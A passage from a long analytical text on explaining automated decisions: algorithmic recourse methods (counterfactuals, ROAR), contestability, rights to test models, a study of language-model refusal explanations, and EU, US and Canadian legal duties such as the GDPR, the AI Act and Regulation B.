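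None of these trials varied the reasons and the response separately. A hospital group could do so by randomly assigning wards to four versions of the same alert, with or without reasons and with or without a specified response. It would need to record what staff did after each alert as well as how many patients survived. Otherwise, if survival didn't improve, it couldn't tell whether the treatment had failed or staff hadn't given it.

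## What the affected person can do: changing the result or contesting it

Hospitals and colleges can use a prediction to help a patient or student, but a refused loan applicant has to act for herself. What she should do depends on whether the refusal was right.

Suppose the bank's records show that she has too much card debt. If the debt is hers, she can pay it off and apply again. This is recourse, in which she accepts the decision and changes her situation to get a better one. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, paying off her own cards won't help, so she needs to contest the decision by showing the bank that it was wrong. According to Huang and Grote, recourse aims to change a future decision, while contesting aims to change a past one. Recourse usually assumes that she and the bank are cooperating, but when it comes to contesting, a bank may prefer that she never finds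 the mistake.

### Finding the nearest approval

Most recourse methods start from a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more in the bank". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find one by searching for an imaginary applicant *x′* who gets the desired output *y′* and differs as little as possible from the real applicant *x*. Their software looks for the *x′* that minimises:

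*λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the imaginary applicant, and *d* is the distance between the two applicants. The software finds the best *x′*, increases *λ* so that missing the desired output costs more, and repeats this until the output is close enough. The distance adds up the changes in all features:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

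MAD*ₖ* is the median distance from the median value of feature *k*, which measures how much the feature usually varies between people. Dividing by it puts dollars and late payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences favours answers that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

The smallest change that would alter a decision may be one the affected person can't make. Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict first-year law school grades from students' race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. They then looked for the smallest changes that would give a student an average prediction. For Black students, these always included changing their race to white. With a cruder way of measuring the size of a change, one result also called for a grade average of 8.4, although the real students in the examples had averages between 2.4 and 3.7.

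### Changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to changes open to the person. Their software finds the action *a* that minimises cost(*a*), subject to two conditions:

*f*(*x* + *a*) = "approve" and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

The set *A*(*x*) contains the actions available to this applicant. She can't change her age, for example, and she can gain a degree but not lose one. For models that add up weighted features, the software either finds the easiest action that would get her approved or proves that none exists. If none exists, the bank will keep refusing her for as long as it uses the model.

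Whether people have recourse depends partly on how developers build the model. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on 30,000 credit records. The models were about equally accurate, but only some gave every refused person a way to get approved. One obstacle was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan. Replacing "ever" with "recently" would let people recover from an old default.

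In another test, the researchers left people under 35 out of the training data. They measured the difficulty of recourse by how many percentiles a person would have to move on at least one feature. For the typical refused young adult, this rose from 14 to 66. A bank could run such an audit before using a model.

Some changes improve an applicant's score without making the applicant more likely to repay. For a 28-year-old applicant, the software's list of changes included making one payment 60 to 89 days late, which the applicant had never done. A lender should check that its advice improves the chance of repayment as well as the score.

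### When one change affects another

A counterfactual describes the situation an applicant needs to reach but not how to reach it. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that lends if an applicant's salary plus five times her bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000.

| Advice | New salary | New balance | Total |
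|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $25,000 more | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Save $5,000 more | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Earn $10,000 more and save 30% of it | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |
| The same, if the bank might raise its cut-off to $235,000 | $89,000 | $29,200 | $235,000 |

The first two rows each change one number and keep the other fixed. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases their balance, and a $10,000 raise is enough. Advice that leaves out this effect sets the raise at two and a half times what she needs.

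Ignoring such effects can also make the advice fail. If a bank counts both savings and card debt, an applicant who follows its advice to repay $2,000 of debt might take the money from her savings and be refused again. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual reliably gives the promised result only if the changed features don't affect any others. They propose searching for the easiest action after taking these effects into account. This requires knowing how the features affect each other, which a bank rarely does. Even knowing the average effect may not be enough, because this applicant may spend her whole raise on rent even if people save 30% of their salary on average.

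### When the model changes

It may take her a year to get the raise, and the bank may have updated its model by then. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that the easier advice is to follow, the more likely an update is to invalidate it. In its experiments, updates could also invalidate advice that accounted for causal effects.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, a method for finding advice that would still work after the worst model update within a chosen range. In the last row of the table, the applicant needs a raise of $14,000 instead of $10,000 to be safe against a higher cut-off, and the extra effort is wasted if the cut-off stays the same. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) presents a method that reduces this waste when the bank can partly predict how its model will change.

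The published results for ROAR are only partly reproducible. *RecourseBench* (2026) came within 15% of the original figures on 36 of 72 measures. ROAR's advice succeeded about as often as reported, but the effort needed to follow it often differed from the published figures.

A bank could also promise that if she follows its advice within a year, it will judge her next application by the old rule. The bank would then bear the risk of the update, which seems fair because the bank decides when to change the model.

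### True reasons, useless advice

A refusal letter can give a true reason and still mislead the applicant about what would get her approved. In the earlier example, both lenders could truthfully write that the applicant's income was too low. Raising her income would be enough for Lender B to approve her, but Lender A would refuse her again because of her debt.

Lender A has two separate grounds for refusing her, while Lender B has only one, the combination of low income and high debt. To be useful, a letter has to mention at least one fact from each ground.

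*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether explanations by 20 language models meet this standard. The cases came from seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone made the family ineligible. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the rule on assets but left out the home, so a family that followed its explanation would have reduced its assets and been refused again.

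An explanation passed the test if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. The table covers cases with several grounds for refusal. Model size is the number of adjustable values in the model.

| Models | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models (8–21 billion) | 23–70%, depending on the model |
| 4 larger open models (27–32 billion) | 44–97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |

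The best models rarely fail, though their average fell to 84% for refusals with four or more separate grounds. Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their results from 40–77% to 89–99%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal also helped the weaker models, but asking them to tell the person exactly what to change did not.

The test is lenient, because an explanation can pass without mentioning the change that would work. Arunkumar also had 13 models advise the person directly and then applied the changes they proposed. The advice worked in only 8–56% of cases, depending on the model.

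Checking that an explanation's reasons are true doesn't show whether acting on it would work. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, this check scored 0.49 at identifying the explanations that would. When Arunkumar asked another language model, GPT-6 Luna, whether acting on the explanation would work, its answers scored 0.97. An agency that audits its letters should ask that question or, better still, have its software work out and list all the grounds for the decision.

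Some people cannot reasonably do anything to change the result. In the three benefit programmes, this was true of 45–86% of the possible cases with several grounds for refusal, because facts such as citizenship ruled the applicant out. These percentages count combinations the rules allow, not real applicants, among whom the share could be much lower. A letter listing things to fix would mislead someone in this position. It should say that nothing they can reasonably change will help, and explain how to object if the facts are wrong.

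### What it means for a decision to be wrong

To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know what would count as a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay. Suppose it lends when the chance of repayment is above 86%, and its model gives her 83%. If the true chance for people with her features is 90%, the bank has broken its own rule. If the true chance is 83% but she would in fact have repaid, it followed the rule and still misjudged her. These are the top two of four levels, listed from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

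| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The decision misjudges what she would do | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic | The decision doesn't follow from her true features and the bank's accepted risk | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
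| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanation methods reach only the bottom two levels, even when people's intuitions are correct. Suppose a counterfactual shows a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with $100 more in savings. She may reasonably think that she and an otherwise identical applicant with that extra $100 deserve the same decision. If she is right, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant.

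LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chances, which seems backwards. That suggests the model's estimates are wrong for some similar applicants, but correcting them might not change any decision. An anchor describes how the model treats most people who fit a rule. If that treatment conflicts with a good reason for lending, the model is wrong about some of those people, though not necessarily about her. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so neither finding obliges the bank to reverse its decision.

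Evidence too weak to justify reversing a decision may still be enough to start a review. Huang and Grote distinguish these two standards of evidence and ask only for the lower one. A refused loan applicant usually can't prove her case before anyone agrees to examine it, so a bank that demanded proof at the start would block most valid complaints.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the bank's own standards.

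#### Equally good models that disagree

Developers can train many models on the same data by the same process, varying only details such as the random starting point. The models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular applicant. If 30 out of 100 would approve her and 70 would refuse, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model picked at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her.

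The disagreement shows that chance played a large part in her result, which is a strong reason for a person to review her case but a weaker reason to reverse the decision. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her is correct, the bank's model is one of the 70 that got it right.

#### Wrong data

If a bank's model would approve a rejected applicant with a corrected record, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To show that the model would approve her, the applicant needs to see the data it used and have a way to rerun it.

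A counterfactual is a poor tool for finding such errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, whereas showing her the file would reveal it directly.

#### Facts the model left out

A student accused of having AI write her essay could show dated drafts. Huang and Grote also describe a vegan patient, Yaojun, whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, plausibly because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

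Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a proof that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when given more information. A real bank has no tested model that includes the new facts, so an employee has to weigh them. The employee also has to allow for applicants' tendency to submit only the facts that help them.

All this would cost the bank money and might expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable for a decision-maker to automate its decisions at all if it can't support the people who contest them.

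### Discrimination and the right to test the system

The bank's own standards don't cover every complaint. For example, using race to predict repayment would be discrimination even if it made the predictions more accurate. A counterfactual can be direct evidence of such discrimination, because the complaint is about what affected the model's output, not whether the prediction was correct. Huang and Grote argue that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough by itself to contest a rejection. The law-school model produced counterfactuals of this kind. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part.

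The counterfactuals that reveal discrimination are mostly useless for recourse, because they involve things that people can't easily change, such as race and sex. A company that sends only practical advice will never send them. Testing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination, because a model might reject a Black woman who would have been accepted as a white man but not as a white woman or a Black man. Five yes-or-no features give 31 combinations to test, and six give 63.

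Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people choose the tests themselves. Each person could query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit protects other people's data and makes the model harder to copy, but some people will run out of queries before they find the problem.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a right to test the model behind a decision. A rejected person could request access within 30 days and run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that assessed them. They would see how the score changed, but not how the model works. In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Crossing the pass mark gives her grounds for appeal, and the employer then has to justify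 the difference. A smaller change, such as a move of more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, could also count.

Some discrimination would escape these tests. If Maria changes only her name, the model may still infer her ethnicity from her postcode. A dishonest company could also make its system behave better whenever it detects a test, as carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and penalties for this.

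The tests show only what the model would have done, so they are also harder to use when a person makes the final decision. Stewart would still hold the employer responsible for a suspicious score, because if the score made no difference, the employer would have to explain why it uses the system.

#### What court cases can show

Stewart also compared 168 legal disputes about algorithms, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained evidence about the system won or settled 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those without it won or settled one of 11. Among those with evidence, the success rate was about the same whether the organisation had explained its decision well, poorly or not at all.

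Stewart warns that these figures don't show that access to evidence wins cases, because lawyers choose strong cases and judges may be more willing to grant access in those cases. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and in borderline cases recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Claimants with specific claims would tend to do better even without access. Government agencies and well-funded groups also brought 85 of the 109 cases with access. A stronger argument for a right to test is that nobody can check a bank's stated reason without some way to examine the decision.

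### Happier applicants and fewer appeals

An explanation also changes how people feel about a decision, whether or not they can use the explanation. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions* (Langer and Valera, 2024), 138 people imagined that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. Each person read five letters and rated them from 1 to 5.

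| Letter | Fairness | Attractiveness of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| A reason, such as "insufficient monthly income" | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Advice, such as "increase your monthly income by 10%" | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Giving any reason produced most of the effect, and advice added a little more. Participants thought advice to borrow 10% less was easier to follow than advice to earn 10% more, but the advice to borrow less made the bank less attractive, perhaps because they had imagined needing the whole amount.

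Nobody had to follow the advice, and it was not based on a real model. People would presumably have liked the letters just as much if the advice had been false. Langer and Valera warn that someone who follows a bank's advice and is refused again may react particularly badly. The failures that Arunkumar found could therefore undo the goodwill that a lender's letters had earned.

Explanations may also make people less likely to object. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some got no explanation, some learned how the AI worked, and others learned how it had reached its recommendation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was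 reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The release presents this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. That view has some merit, because an appeal takes time and money, and a person who understands why she lost may be better off not pursuing a hopeless one. Courts also owe people respect, and participants who got an explanation felt more respected. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

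But a court can make people feel respected without giving them anything they could check. The reported averages don't separate sound rulings from mistaken ones, so appeals could have fallen partly because people who should have appealed didn't. The results show that explanations made the process seem more legitimate, but a persuasive explanation of a bad ruling might have the same effect.

Appeals are one of the ways institutions discover their mistakes, so it matters whether an explanation helps people judge their own case or only makes them think better of the institution. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. Ten of the wrong refusals are then reviewed. If a polite letter improves everyone's opinion of the bank but reduces appeals to 40% in both groups, only eight are reviewed. An explanation that helped people judge their own case would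 lower appeals among the 80 who were rightly refused and raise them among the 20 who were not. To find out which kind of explanation an institution is using, researchers would have to include decisions they know to be wrong and count the appeals in each group separately.

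## What the law requires, and whether current methods meet it

Legal duties limit institutions' freedom to choose what to tell people. The main rules in the European Union, the United States and Canada differ in who must explain what and what happens if they don't.

| Rule | Who must explain to whom | What | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | The organisation behind a fully automated decision, to the affected person | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | When it collects the data, and within a month of a request | Human review, a complaint to the data protection authority, a lawsuit |
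| EU Consumer Credit Directive | The lender, to the applicant | The logic of an automated credit assessment and its effect on the decision | On request, under rules that apply from 20 November 2026 | Human review of the assessment and the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The developer, to the organisation using the system | How to interpret and oversee the system | Before use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Orders and fines from regulators |
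| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system, to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision | A complaint to the authority, but no right to a new decision |
| US credit law | The lender, to the refused applicant | The specific principal reasons | Within 30 days, or on request | A lawsuit, or action by the regulator |
| US medical software rule | The developer, to the doctor | The basis of each recommendation | When the doctor uses the software | Without it, the software counts as a medical device |
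| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The bank or insurer, to its supervisor | How it controls the risks of its models | From May 2027 | Action by the supervisor |

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR allows an organisation to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on someone solely by automated means only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to explanation existed. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of that argument.

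The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the agency would have no duty to give one and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

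The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, so she went to court again.

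An expert appointed by the second court thought the company would have to give her the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The CJEU held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation satisfies this duty. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

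By this standard, both banks in the earlier example would probably fail. The first bank's letter about card balances gives a reason that the neural network hardly used, so it doesn't describe the principles actually applied. The second bank's full twelve-factor formula does describe them, but few applicants could follow it. The second bank could fix this by also listing the factors that counted most against the applicant.

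The CJEU requires an explanation to be faithful and clear. It also confirmed that the applicant may see and correct her own data, but it didn't say that she must receive enough information to check whether the explanation is faithful. Even a true counterfactual may reveal little about a complex model, and it rarely proves that the decision was wrong.

#### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such blanket exceptions. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

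A company therefore can't end the matter by declaring its model secret. But few people would pursue a case over €10 a month for as long as this one took. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Why Article 86 may not reach credit scoring

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, while the AI Act also covers systems that assist a human decision-maker. Article 13 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the outputs, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, overrule it and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Adding explanations won't necessarily achieve this, since in experiments they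 made medical students and lay people more likely to follow wrong advice.

Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and procedures for checking systems. The amended *Article 113* of the AI Act sets a new date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring. For AI in medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

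Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Most medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86 when an AI tool reads their chest X-ray at a routine appointment.

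It isn't clear whether Article 86 already applies. The amended law postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of developers and users. It doesn't mention Article 86, so on a literal reading the right took effect on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the Act. But a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies in December 2027.

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that it therefore doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. Under Article 18 of the directive, applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and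 its effects on the decision. A lender can't avoid this duty by having a loan officer sign off on the result, because the duty applies even when the assessment is only partly automated.

Górski's conclusion is too broad, however. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. If a loan officer decides on a mortgage after considering an AI score alongside other evidence, without drawing strongly on the score, the GDPR right wouldn't apply either, so Article 86 might be the applicant's only right to an explanation. Even for smaller loans, Article 86 could cover anything the directive leaves out, though courts will have to decide how much that is.

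### US law: reasons for borrowers, evidence for doctors

US credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't reach the lender's minimum score, or citing its internal policy, isn't specific enough. If the lender breaks these rules, she can sue for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

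The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. It adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that she hasn't lived at her address long enough. A letter can therefore comply and still leave her unsure what to change.

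In 2022 the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, stated in a circular that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The duty would remain even if the CFPB withdrew these circulars, because Regulation B itself makes no exception for complex models.

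The commentary accepts more than one method for finding the principal reasons for a refusal based on a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. They also assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a points formula but not of a neural network. SHAP can supply such scores for a network, but its rankings can vary between runs, so a lender would have trouble showing that the four reasons it gives are the principal ones.

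#### Software that a doctor can check

For medical software, US law uses explainability to decide what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
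- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

FDA guidance explains how developers can meet the last condition. They should describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches recommendations and how well it performed in tests. They should also show doctors which relevant facts about the patient are missing. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

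Black boxes remain legal under this rule. Software counts as a medical device if doctors can't review the basis of its recommendations, and the FDA can then require evidence that it is safe and effective. This approach resembles London's argument that good test results can make up for a missing explanation. The chest X-ray tool is a device because it analyses images, even if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations.

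The exemption also assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation will judge it well, but the physicians who rated passages from textbooks and guidelines didn't always do so.

### Canada's rules for banks and insurers

From 1 May 2027, Guideline E-23 from OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, will require federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, and rate the risk of each one. They must manage those risks from a model's design to its retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models. Explainability is one of the factors they must consider.

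The guideline gives a refused applicant no new rights, but OSFI can ask a bank how it understands and controls its model before any customer complains. As a supervisor, OSFI can also examine the model as a whole, which an applicant with only a refusal letter can't do.

### Ranking explanation methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best fit the AI Act. A lawyer on the team translated the Act's duties into properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and decided which were mandatory. The team then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings into a score with a maximum of 1.

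| Part of the AI Act | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanations for affected people | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |
| Articles 13 and 14: instructions and oversight | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence plots (0.65) |
| Article 11: technical documentation | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence plots (0.70) |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules. The ranking excludes methods that don't fit the purpose. For example, a partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature, so it can't explain one person's refusal under Article 86.

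The Article 86 score is the average of three marks. SHAP got 5 out of 5 for faithfulness (1.0), 4 for robustness (0.8) and 3 for brevity (0.6), which gives 0.80. The marks are based on the team's reading of earlier research. ChatGPT generated the first set, and the team revised every mark.

SHAP's lead depends on a generous mark for faithfulness. The team gave it the full 5, but acknowledges that this mark applies to exact SHAP values, and most users calculate approximations. Létoffé and colleagues showed that even exact values can mislead. If SHAP got 3 for faithfulness, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly behind anchors. The team checked whether different legal weights would change the ranking, but not whether different marks would.

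The ranking below SHAP means little. By the same formula, DiCE, a counterfactual method, scores 0.67 for Article 86, which ties it with the third-place method. Counterfactuals are also the only kind of explanation here that resembles what the CJEU suggested, although the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR.

The ranking can help an engineer choose a method to try first. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. It also doesn't show that anyone would understand the explanation. Article 86 requires clear explanations, but the ranking measures only how short they are, and an applicant may not understand even a short list of SHAP values.

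### What legal experts made of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed such explanations to legal experts. The team contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and AI. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the team held six follow-up interviews. The experts imagined advising a bank whose model had refused two customers, one of them by mistake. For each refusal, they saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two explanations of the individual decision. These came from SHAP, DiCE or LORE. LORE states the rule that led to the refusal and one that would have led to approval.

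The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The chart of the whole model did worst because it showed nothing about the customer's own case. One expert thought it might mislead people into moving money from savings to a current account. Opinions on the other explanations were mixed. Several experts wanted plain text instead of charts.

A small majority of the experts who saw the counterfactuals thought a customer could use them to contest the refusal. But they considered these explanations inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but didn't help assess the risk of discrimination. Knowing whether the refusal was a mistake made no apparent difference to the experts' views, which is reasonable because a refused customer doesn't know either.

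Nine experts are too few to represent the legal profession, and they were guessing what an average customer would understand. They also saw the raw output of explanation software with a short description, and one expert called this a good intermediate stage before a final product. A bank could turn the same information into a readable letter. The study is better evidence that banks shouldn't send customers the unedited output than that the explanation methods are useless.

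### A "regulatory fiction"?

Górski draws a more radical conclusion from similar evidence:

1. Researchers designed technical explanations for developers, who use them to find faults in models.
2. Consumers need information that helps them understand a decision and protect their interests.
3. A list of feature weights doesn't give them that, and neither does a statement that the bank used AI.
4. A bank that provides only such explanations complies with the law on paper without helping anyone, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

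Górski argues that the bank also owes a legal justification. People expect a judge to state the facts and the law and show how the ruling follows from them, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't justify the ruling merely by saying that the expert has decided. Similarly, a bank shouldn't justify its decision merely by citing a credit agency's score.

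A bank might justify refusing a loan by stating that the applicant has €400 left each month after rent and bills, that the repayments would be €380, and that its policy requires a margin of at least €100. She could dispute any of these figures or object to the policy. She could also check whether the bank complied with the law, since the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate financial information. A SHAP chart would give her much less information for challenging the refusal.

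Someone can write a justification after the fact for almost any decision, as with the letter about card balances. *Loomis*, a US case Górski mentions, shows the danger. Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing, even though its maker kept the calculations secret, because judges had to have separate reasons for the sentence. A defendant can examine those reasons but can't find out how much the secret score influenced the judge.

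Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Without some such reliable check, the justifications could be as unfaithful as language models' other explanations.

The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which rules out a justification unrelated to how the system reached its result. Despite the paper's title, Górski doesn't want to abolish technical explanations, and interprets the right to explanation as covering both these and justifications. The bank could then send the applicant a justification and keep technical evidence to show an auditor that its model relied on the reasons given.

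### What a weak duty can still achieve

One reply to Górski is that even a duty that produces poor letters can force organisations to keep and disclose records. When the AI Act's postponed duties take effect, developers will have to document the design, logic and performance of high-risk systems, and organisations using those systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. US lenders generally have to keep an application and the reasons for refusing it for 25 months. An applicant who sues can then ask for specific records. In the Austrian case, the customer's request revealed that the information she had received didn't match the assessment behind the refusal. Such evidence may matter more than the letter itself, as Stewart's comparison of legal disputes tentatively suggested.

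A duty to explain can also influence which model a bank chooses. Górski cites research finding that banks tended to prefer simple models that were accurate enough, and reports that legal requirements are one of the main reasons organisations adopt rules on explainability. If a lender uses a points formula because it would struggle to explain a neural network, applicants benefit even if they never read the letters explaining its decisions.

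However, records help only people who know they can ask for them. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) proposes that explanations include information about legal rights. A refusal letter could tell the applicant how to request her data and a human review, and which authority handles complaints. This would cost the bank almost nothing and wouldn't require explaining the model.

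A weak duty could also do harm if false but convincing letters made people less inclined to appeal, as explanations did in the Dublin study of imagined court rulings. Regulators could guard against this by sampling refusal letters, changing the facts each one cites and rerunning the model. To make this possible, lenders would have to keep each refused applicant's data and the version of the model that assessed her.
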